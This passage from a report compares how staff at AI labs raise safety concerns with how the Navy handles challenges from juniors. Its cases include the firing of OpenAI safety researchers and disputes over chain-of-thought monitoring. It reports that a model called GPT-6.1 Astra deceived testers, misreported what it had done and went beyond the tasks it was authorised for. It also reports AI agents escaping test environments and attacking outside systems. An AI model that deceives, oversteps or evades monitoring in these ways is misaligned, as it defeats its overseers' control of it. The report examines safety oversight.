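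OpenAI nonetheless made concessions after the press reported the debate. Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use* reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called the company's safety executives to Ottawa and said he would look at how the company escalates such cases. In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. British Columbia has since also sued, arguing that the company could have prevented the shooting if it had followed its human reviewers' advice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

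OpenAI committed to notifying the authorities about credible threats, but a blog post it published after the first lawsuits still uses both old conditions, "imminent and credible". If the company applies those words as it did in 2025, an employee with a similar case would face the same obstacle.

### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks testers had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

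Frenkel and colleagues write that security concerns "raised by its researchers" led to the decision, which could suggest that staff had rebelled. The other accounts point to routine testing. Mint attributes the findings to the safety team, whose job is to look for such faults before a release, and Jain explained the decision publicly on the company's behalf. No published account describes anyone who wanted to launch the model anyway, or a researcher who had to go over a manager's head, though there may have been such a dispute in private.

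Testers asked whether the model stayed within its instructions and found that it did not. The people in charge accepted this, so the naval progression from questioning to forceful backup ended at the question. This looks less like forceful backup than like a failed Navy inspection, after which the ship stays in port until the crew has fixed the fault.

OpenAI stopped the release because of test results, although two of its employees had earlier heard that tests must not delay a release. The decision was a setback for the company, which announced it the day before its annual developer conference and had designed the model to handle longer tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. Jain said the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that persistence and overstepping seem to be related, so OpenAI had to choose how much overstepping to accept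 in exchange for persistence.

This outcome doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI had learned to listen to its staff, because by late September the company had strong outside reasons to be cautious. The Hugging Face breach had led to a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, OpenAI had just paused work on its most capable models after the incident of 20 September, and Altman had publicly backed a slower pace of AI development. A launch that went wrong that month would have been very damaging. A similar result in a quiet month, with a competitor about to release a stronger model, would be better evidence about the culture.

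Presenting the concern as a test result probably also helped. The testers could show repeated failures against a standard, while the two employees who wrote about monitoring had only a prediction. This is a reason to turn as many concerns as possible into tests, but somebody still has to raise those that have no test.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Models at other labs have also caused trouble during testing. Frenkel and colleagues report that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge. As with the OpenAI incident, these cases raise the question of whether anyone saw an early sign or wrote an email that an executive answered with a deadline. Neither Frenkel and colleagues nor Sabin, who mentions the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, reports whether this happened.

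This doesn't show that staff at the other labs had no concerns or always got a hearing. OpenAI published a detailed chronology of its own missed signals after an incident that visibly damaged another company. It also faces lawsuits in which lawyers look for evidence of internal warnings. Reporters have concentrated on OpenAI because its models account for the largest known number of troubling incidents. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and critic of the company, told the *Times* that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have very bad security and sloppy training practices, but that the other companies were not much better. He has followed the industry closely, but he worked at only one of the companies he was comparing.

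The older evidence from outside OpenAI is thin. Two people from Google DeepMind signed the 2024 open letter, but it did not describe a particular warning that Google had rejected. Platformer saw in the letter a pattern familiar from Meta, Google and Twitter, which had hired idealistic people to build safeguards against their platforms' harms. Those earlier disputes concerned social media more than frontier models, but they suggest that friction between safety staff and the managers who run products is common in large technology companies. It would be surprising if Anthropic, Google and Meta had escaped it.

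## What happened when lab staff took their concerns outside, or left?

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had argued for changes inside the company over the summer while also working with researchers outside it. OpenAI says it fired all three for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers call this a pretext and believe the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. Both sides have made long public statements, but OpenAI still hasn't said exactly what it believes they did wrong.

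### What they had argued for

Much of the dispute concerns the written reasoning of AI models. Since late 2024, OpenAI and its competitors have built models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers read this writing, called the chain of thought, to see what a model is planning. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve this "rare glimpse" into a model's decisions. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

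A company could choose a design that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Such a model might reason for longer, but the people supervising it would see less of its reasoning. Staff at AI companies were discussing such designs in summer 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them.

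Balesni roughly followed the naval order of escalation. He posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

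After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, but people at the company disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he told colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its technical contact for METR. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

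Both men got more of a hearing than the two employees who had emailed executives about monitoring. Balesni reached the board, and Korbak got a role in the investigation whose limits he had criticised. But neither seems to have won the argument, because METR's inquiry stayed limited and OpenAI has not announced adopting Balesni's proposal.

### From a leak to three dismissals

On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he also voiced concern about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, he acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The problem Balesni wanted to prevent had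 therefore already begun to some extent.

Within weeks, OpenAI announced internally that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the team suspected that Greenblatt was the source and wanted to read the researchers' Signal chats with him. The team found that some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings.

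Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He says he was told the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company told him on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked its intellectual property. All three say they never received a written explanation.

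The Wall Street Journal first reported the news on 1 October, citing sources who said the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not name them, but said three people had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outside specialists. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

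OpenAI's management saw the letter before it became public. On 7 October a research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. Two days later the company published a longer statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They praised the three fired researchers for their willingness to challenge ideas, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

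### What the two sides agree on

The two sides have more in common than the tone of the dispute suggests.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did they raise safety concerns inside? | Yes, and it says it encouraged this | Yes |
| Did they deal with outside safety researchers? | Yes | Yes, within their mandate and in discussion with board members and executives |
| Did they use Signal? | Yes; the company had not approved it, and it was one reason among several | Korbak says he did, and calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
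| Did they share secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information more than once | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside |
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | For breaking its rules on information | For putting safety first or working closely with outsiders |
| Has OpenAI explained itself? | It keeps individual employment matters private | Only in conversation, and vaguely |

The main disagreement is over what the researchers told outsiders, and neither side has made any evidence public. Disappearing messages gave investigators a fair reason for suspicion because nobody can now read them, but that also means nobody can use them to show that the chats contained secrets. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information. METR has since hired him.

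The researchers' claim is easier to check. They wrote in their letter that they had communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If that is true, OpenAI's executives know it, and there are presumably emails. But permission to talk to someone about a topic does not cover everything said to them, so even a clear authorisation would not disprove the company's charge.

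In reply, OpenAI told NPR, in a story that KJZZ carried, that all three researchers had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling went further than their work with an outside evaluator. Nobody outside the company can test this. If the breach did go "beyond" the letter, the researchers have either left something out or do not know what else the company found. OpenAI has not said whether it told them. Balesni has invited the company to write to him with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

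Both accounts may be largely honest. The researchers say they kept to the "working norms of the time", which suggests that people at OpenAI commonly talked to outside safety researchers without asking permission each time. After the leak, the company may have started enforcing its written rules, and so punished the researchers for breaking a rule that it had long let staff ignore. This is only a guess, and it would not explain the third dismissal.

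### Jasmine Wang's case

Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work, and nobody removed it after she asked the IT department to do so nearly a year before her dismissal. She says that in September she mistakenly opened a sensitive email addressed to the executive, reported this immediately, and did not share the contents.

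OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. This seems to support Wang's claim that she had it legitimately, so the company probably objected to how she used it. "Repeatedly" and "by mistake" are hard to reconcile, but the mail system probably recorded what she opened and when, so a court or an independent investigator could settle the point fairly easily.

This charge involves no outside organisation, although in the first reports all three were accused of sharing information with one. OpenAI dismissed her in the same hour as two people suspected of leaking, so colleagues and the press would naturally assume she had leaked too. She has complained of vague rumours inside the company that discredit the three.

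Wang also had a higher profile in the debate about AI risk than her job suggests. According to the researchers' letter, she was the first to use "pacing" to mean slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety research can catch up. That summer she had signed a public petition that used the word. By the researchers' count, nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed it, so signing alone does not explain why the company fired her. But she was more prominent than most of the other signers, and managers who wanted to be rid of a critic could have used the inbox as a pretext.

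### The letter from Congress

On the day the news broke, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. He promised to demand transparency, and on 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes 11 sets of questions that the lawmakers wanted answered by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent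 oversight was in place.

"Whistleblowers" is a loose description here, and the lawmakers more carefully wrote "apparent whistleblowers". METR and Redwood Research can advise a company and publish what they find, but they can't order it to do anything. The law described earlier mostly protects reports to authorities or to people inside the company.

The letter also drew on the earlier warnings about monitoring. Casar had led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI on 10 August about the Hugging Face breach. In October the lawmakers pointed out that the company's 31 August reply had not mentioned the two employees who had warned executives beforehand.

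Press coverage through the end of November mentions no reply from OpenAI to the October letter, though the company may have replied privately. OpenAI did reply in August, but Rep. Greg Casar called that response "insufficient" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

Casar could do little more than complain, since his letters carry no legal force. In August, The Next Web pointed out that only one congressional request about the breach came from a committee, House Homeland Security, which asked for a briefing. That may change, because Democrats take control of both chambers, with the power to issue subpoenas, on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Their tracker of what lawmakers plan to investigate shows an already crowded agenda. Its late November entries are mostly about Nvidia and its chief executive, and Casar's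 most recent letter is about Google.

### In the courts

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dismissals, and press reports mention no lawsuit by the three. A lawsuit would at least force OpenAI to give a judge its reasons. A former xAI engineer has sued, saying the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

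California sued OpenAI on 16 November over how the company tested and monitored its models. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the Hugging Face breach on an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

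These are allegations, and OpenAI will contest them. The suit matters to the dismissed researchers mainly because the state may obtain internal documents that could show what managers did with earlier warnings, and perhaps how they talked about the people who gave them.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

OpenAI had previously fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three external researchers, according to The Free Press Journal.

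Aschenbrenner gave his side in an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some leaders, and after a security incident he also sent it to members of the board. He said the company then gave him a formal warning for going to the board. OpenAI later fired him over the brainstorming document and, he said, told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

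thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, noted at the time that the details came from Aschenbrenner alone. On his account, he did almost exactly what naval practice asks. He wrote down a technical concern, took it to his leaders, and escalated it when events seemed to prove him right. The board was the correct next step, and in a nuclear submarine programme the equivalent letter would have gone to the director of Naval Reactors as a matter of routine.

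Aschenbrenner's case also differs from the later one in that he wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more tightly, whereas Balesni and Korbak wanted to show outsiders more. By his account, the company also told him which document he had wrongly shared, while the three say they never learned this about their own cases. His case may partly explain OpenAI's reticence in 2026. As thezvi observes, giving him a specific reason made the company look worse, because he could publish it and people could judge it for themselves.

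Soon afterwards, in June 2024, OpenAI took a step on security by appointing Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board. Nobody has shown that Aschenbrenner's memo influenced the appointment. After losing his job, Aschenbrenner published a widely read series of essays about AI and founded an investment fund. A less well-known engineer in the same position could not count on similar opportunities.

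### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published his farewell letter on X. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other crises, and that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and within the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions.

In the letter he said he had worked on ways to make Anthropic more transparent internally, so he had apparently tried to improve matters before leaving. He gave up a senior job at one of the industry's most valuable companies and said he might study poetry. But he did not name a decision he thought was wrong or a manager who had overruled him, so Anthropic had nothing specific to answer. No change at the company has been traced to his departure.

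KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that a researcher also quit OpenAI that month over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. The company also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. It said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". As in October, the employer attributed the firing to misconduct, the employee attributed it to her objections, and nobody outside the company could check either account.

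A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but the company also loses someone who might have noticed the next one. A Navy sailor can't resign in the middle of a watch. The captain who refused to take the *Plunger* to sea also risked his job, but he forced a decision by doing so over one particular repair.

### The July petition and Jacob Coxon

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, over a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for a slowdown in the most advanced AI development so that safety work could catch up. Wang, who signed it, put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of everyone who works at the frontier labs. Her figures don't show what the other employees thought.

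The signers addressed governments. Wang described the letter as a request to the US government, and the Journal described it as a call for an international effort. Going outside made sense because a lab that slows down alone may fall behind, so an employee who persuades her own manager has not solved the problem. This kind of concern doesn't fit well into a naval chain of command, where someone at the top can order every ship to stop, as the Chief of Naval Operations did in 2017.

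Signing together was also less risky for each person. There are no reports of a company punishing anyone for signing as such, and a manager would find it much harder to dismiss 400 people than three. But a thousand people can only agree on a general demand, so the petition could support a call to slow down but could not specify which test an executive should stop.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which he had joined after working at OpenAI. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, published days earlier, had shaken him. As he left, he warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, and the warning spread widely. Mediafax reports that he accused both companies of playing with people's lives. NDTV reported that month that he resigned before his Anthropic shares had vested, so leaving probably cost him a great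 deal of money.

The Journal's account does not say what Coxon had tried inside Anthropic first. He may not have tried much, since his complaint was about the whole industry. Coxon drew a far larger response than Sharma had seven months earlier. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly backed a slower pace. Altman agreed and promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports that Elon Musk supported a slowdown too, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta did not.

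Coxon's timing probably mattered more than anything he did differently from Sharma. Sharma had warned of dangers in general, while Coxon spoke just after METR published evidence that hundreds of AI agents had attacked a real company. The petition also supplied a word for what the executives were agreeing to. It isn't possible to say how much each contributed, but the METR report was important to all of it, and Korbak was the person at OpenAI who helped METR produce it.

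The executives' agreement also had limits. Altman told reporters in September that spending more on safety would let OpenAI continue to "progress model capability a lot". That position is reasonable, but quite different from what the petitioners wanted.

### Do the dismissals silence other staff?

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and frightened employees can't easily confirm it. thezvi notes that current OpenAI staff have not commented on the case. They may be afraid, but they may also be cautious about discussing colleagues' employment disputes, or privately agree that the company was right.

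OpenAI replies that its researchers have "spirited and highly critical" debates every day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes both claims, and they may both be true, since staff could argue freely in internal chat channels while avoiding any contact with METR. Before the dismissals, Korbak had posted on social media that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say it. Colleagues who had read the post would have reason to wonder whether he really had that freedom, though his firing doesn't prove that he didn't.

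The company has a real need for secrecy, because the design of a frontier model is worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments. The Free Press Journal reports that a Saudi national had been arrested weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Anthropic also protects this kind of information. When it gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October, it told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories it thought were especially likely to leak, including model architectures.

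Secrecy might even serve Balesni's goal. If Astra does use a technique that makes a model stronger but harder to monitor, a leak would help other companies copy it, and Pachocki says he fears such a race. But outsiders can't press a company to give up a design they know nothing about. Balesni says he responded by sharing a proposal that left out the secrets, which was sensible if his account is accurate.

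OpenAI was therefore entitled to look for the source of the leak and dismiss anyone it could show was responsible. But the effect on other staff depends on what they can learn from the case. If they knew that a colleague had sent a confidential design to an outsider, most would conclude that they should not do that. Instead, they know that two people whose work involved talking to outside safety researchers lost their jobs after doing so, and that the company will not say what they did wrong. A careful employee would respond by talking to outsiders less, including in ways OpenAI says it wants.

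Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit limit what OpenAI can disclose about the three, but they don't prevent it from publishing the rules that the letter asked for. The closest it has come so far was on 16 November, when it announced agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems.

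That goes well beyond what outsiders had before the breach. The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. Still, OpenAI did less than Altman had promised in September, when he agreed to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The November agreements are short pilots, and the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat channels. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, and METR had proposed a broader study than the one it got. All three dismissed researchers criticised the terms. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched auditors haggle over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they were having those conversations when Altman had already made a public commitment.

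The rules on conversations with Apollo matter most to an employee with a concern. Apollo's staff may talk freely to people OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

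OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of arrangement, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Written terms give approved staff some protection, because someone who talks to Apollo within them is unlikely to lose her job for it. An engineer who isn't on the list can still write to Apollo about something her managers would prefer not to discuss, but she would have to assume that OpenAI will hear about it.

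## Does an AI lab have the conditions that make naval challenge work?

A frontier AI lab has some of the conditions that help a sailor challenge an officer. Its researchers know their subject well, and many are used to arguing with senior people. But a sailor can rely on a duty to speak up that she and the officer both learned, on a written standard, and on engineers at Naval Reactors who aren't responsible for the ship's schedule. Lab employees have weaker versions of these, and sometimes have none of them.

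Researchers began comparing AI developers with nuclear crews well before the dismissals at OpenAI. They have mostly drawn on studies of high-reliability organisations, which run complex, dangerous equipment for long periods with very few serious accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) argued that when people use AI for something dangerous, the people and the system together must work like such an organisation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommended a strong safety culture but warned that high-reliability practices are "not a panacea".

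In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object to engineers who treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. They write that a culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to override a senior one, but the override holds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. If they are right, teaching lab staff the Navy's vocabulary would achieve little unless the lab also changed what happens after someone speaks up.

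### Duty and permission

The Navy holds a watchstander at fault for keeping quiet, and it disciplined the *Greeneville*'s fire control technician for doing so. OpenAI expects its staff to report misconduct but only encourages them to raise safety concerns, and Anthropic provides a reporting channel but does not require staff to use it. xAI's safety framework says the company "will allow" employees to report noncompliance anonymously. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75 per cent for its "speak-up culture" because the company states its whistleblower protections clearly, though with few details. A lab can apparently score well on this scale without requiring its staff to speak up.

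The difference probably matters most to the person listening. When speaking up is optional, an employee who does it has chosen to complain, so her manager may wonder what she wants. A watchstander who points out a shut valve is doing her job, and the officer was trained to expect it. He has less reason to take it personally, although Oliver's experience suggests that many officers still do.

A duty to speak up doesn't guarantee that people will, as the technician showed. It could also make things worse in a lab that punished silence without protecting people who spoke up, because staff would then have reason to fear both speaking and staying silent.

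### Something to point to

The engine-room watchstander can win her argument by pointing to the written procedure. Labs have written standards too, but it can be very hard to prove that someone has broken them.

GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. Outside safety experts said that the framework then required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a few months later reportedly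 ran on their own for days, which would seem to meet the autonomy condition.

An OpenAI engineer who wanted to challenge the GPT-5.3-Codex launch as a breach of the rules would have had to win two arguments, first about what the rule meant and then about whether the model had an ability that is difficult to measure. OpenAI, which wrote the rule, would have judged both. Naval procedures also need interpretation, but under SUBSAFE a manager who wants to depart from a requirement has to persuade the separate organisation that owns it.

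The AI field doesn't agree about the dangers. *Safety culture for AI is important but isn't going to be*, a summary of a preprint, says this is likely to make a safety culture hard to build, since one usually requires agreement about the risks. It adds that most safety cultures grow around routines such as checklists and exercises, which suit present hazards better than rare or future ones.

Still, some of what went wrong at OpenAI was ordinary. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation, cites three people who said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work and did not always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews. A rule that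 nobody uses a modified sandbox until someone has checked it would be as easy to cite as the pump procedure, and it wouldn't depend on any theory of what future AI will do.

### Two minutes or several months

The *Greeneville*'s technician had about two minutes to mention the number on his screen. Staff at a lab usually have weeks or months to argue about a test plan or a release, so they can gather evidence, write down their concern and ask a colleague to check it. The Navy's strongest reason for obedience, that a crew can't debate in an emergency, also applies much less to a lab.

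But when decisions are slow, objections can go unanswered. On a watch, the officer has to respond to an objection because the pump either starts or it doesn't. An email about monitoring can wait while the tests it concerns continue, and Oliver's letter about battery ventilation seems to have been left waiting in a similar way. A deadline for answering would put some of the pressure of a fast dispute on a slow one.

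Labs also learn more slowly whether a concern was right. *High reliability orgs and AI companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and hospitals get clear feedback because a mistake is likely to cause an accident fairly soon. A watchstander who misreads a valve indicator finds out within minutes, but a researcher who predicts that a new design will make models impossible to supervise may wait years to learn whether she was right, and may never find out. In the meantime, colleagues can come to think of her as an alarmist without any event to correct them.

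One part of a lab's work, monitoring AI agents, does move at the pace of naval operations. The agents act quickly and continuously. Like a naval watch team, the staff who watch for alerts have to decide within minutes or hours whether something odd is dangerous, often at night and with incomplete information. Naval habits should transfer most easily here, including reporting a reading before deciding whether to believe it.

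### Who can stop the work

Yang notes in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* that Naval Reactors has both the technical competence and the authority to oversee the programme. A lab's safety staff may have the competence, but they work for executives who are also responsible for launches.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes testing any organisation that builds or uses frontier AI by asking who can stop a system, rather than only recommend a stop or ask for a delay. It compares this with a rocket launch, in which the controllers ask each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket without anyone at that station having to win an argument first. Kroll and colleagues list a safety review without veto power among the ways AI companies repeat the mistakes behind earlier disasters.

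OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model failed its tests. It isn't public whether the head of safety systems could have stopped that release alone. DT Next reports that, according to employees, Sam Altman is not closely involved in security and Greg Brockman, the president, makes many of the daily decisions. Brockman is responsible for the whole business, so when security conflicts with a launch date, he has to weigh two of his own duties against each other. The director of Naval Reactors also feels pressure from the fleet's schedule, but he won't lose his job for missing it.

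The people who receive concerns can also change quickly. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups. Those groups may have done the work just as well, but an employee worried about catastrophic misuse had to find out who now handled such concerns while the company was recovering from the Hugging Face breach and preparing to go public.

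The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November are more independent but have less power. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask the team to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The team can embarrass the company, which may be enough in some cases, but it can't hold a launch.

### Secrets, and who may hear them

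The Navy protects its reactor designs at least as strictly as OpenAI protects its models. Yet secrecy gets in the way of a sailor's challenge less, because the sailor can tell an inspector or an engineer at Naval Reactors headquarters everything about the plant without leaking anything. At a lab, the technical experts who don't depend on the launch mostly work somewhere else, at METR or Redwood Research for example. A researcher who wants an independent opinion therefore has to take her concern across the company's security boundary, which is where Balesni and Korbak got into trouble.

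A government regulator with expert staff could play the same part as Naval Reactors. The whistleblower laws already allow some reports to officials, but few officials could judge a dispute about model design.

Secrecy can also keep a warning from colleagues. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* describes how high-reliability organisations circulate the description of an anomaly or near miss widely, rather than along a fixed reporting path, in the hope that someone with the right expertise will see it. OpenAI's habits have suited this quite well. According to NDTV, most of the company's code sat in a single shared store, so anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects, though OpenAI says it kept its most sensitive work apart.

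The same openness worries security staff, and the alleged bugging at OpenAI suggests they have reason to worry. In late October a security start-up also claimed to have broken into Anthropic's systems and reached chat channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August, one source told Reuters. Tighter access will probably protect the company's secrets, but fewer people will see a strange log entry from another team. Nobody has published evidence on how large this effect is.

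### What a junior person stands to lose

A sailor who refuses an order risks punishment under military law and a poor report from the officer she contradicted. A lab employee who refuses an instruction risks being fired, usually without notice, and perhaps losing shares worth more than several years' pay. The industry is also small, so her next employer may have heard about her refusal.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, while private companies build most of the leading models. Most lab staff are therefore in the less protected group. This doesn't show that the Navy protects sailors better, because they have their own military rules.

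*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often whistleblowers suffer for reporting. It covers 30 cases randomly selected from public lists of notable whistleblowers in 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent of these whistleblowers, and reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent. The figures are ranges because some information was missing. The lists favour famous cases, so less publicised reports may end better for the people who make them, and someone who objects in a meeting probably runs a much smaller risk than any of the 30 did.

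Unlike sailors, lab staff can resign, and other companies want their skills. This is an advantage, but it may weaken challenge inside a lab, since leaving can look easier than a long argument with one's manager. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed, warned her former colleagues about what staying involves: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI denies that this is why it dismissed her.

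### Silence, or warnings that change nothing?

Naval training mainly addresses juniors who see an error and say nothing. Labs may have a different problem, in which people speak freely but no action follows. OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day, and the cases largely support this. Two employees wrote to top executives about monitoring, about a dozen argued over the Canadian user, and Balesni took his proposal as far as a board member.

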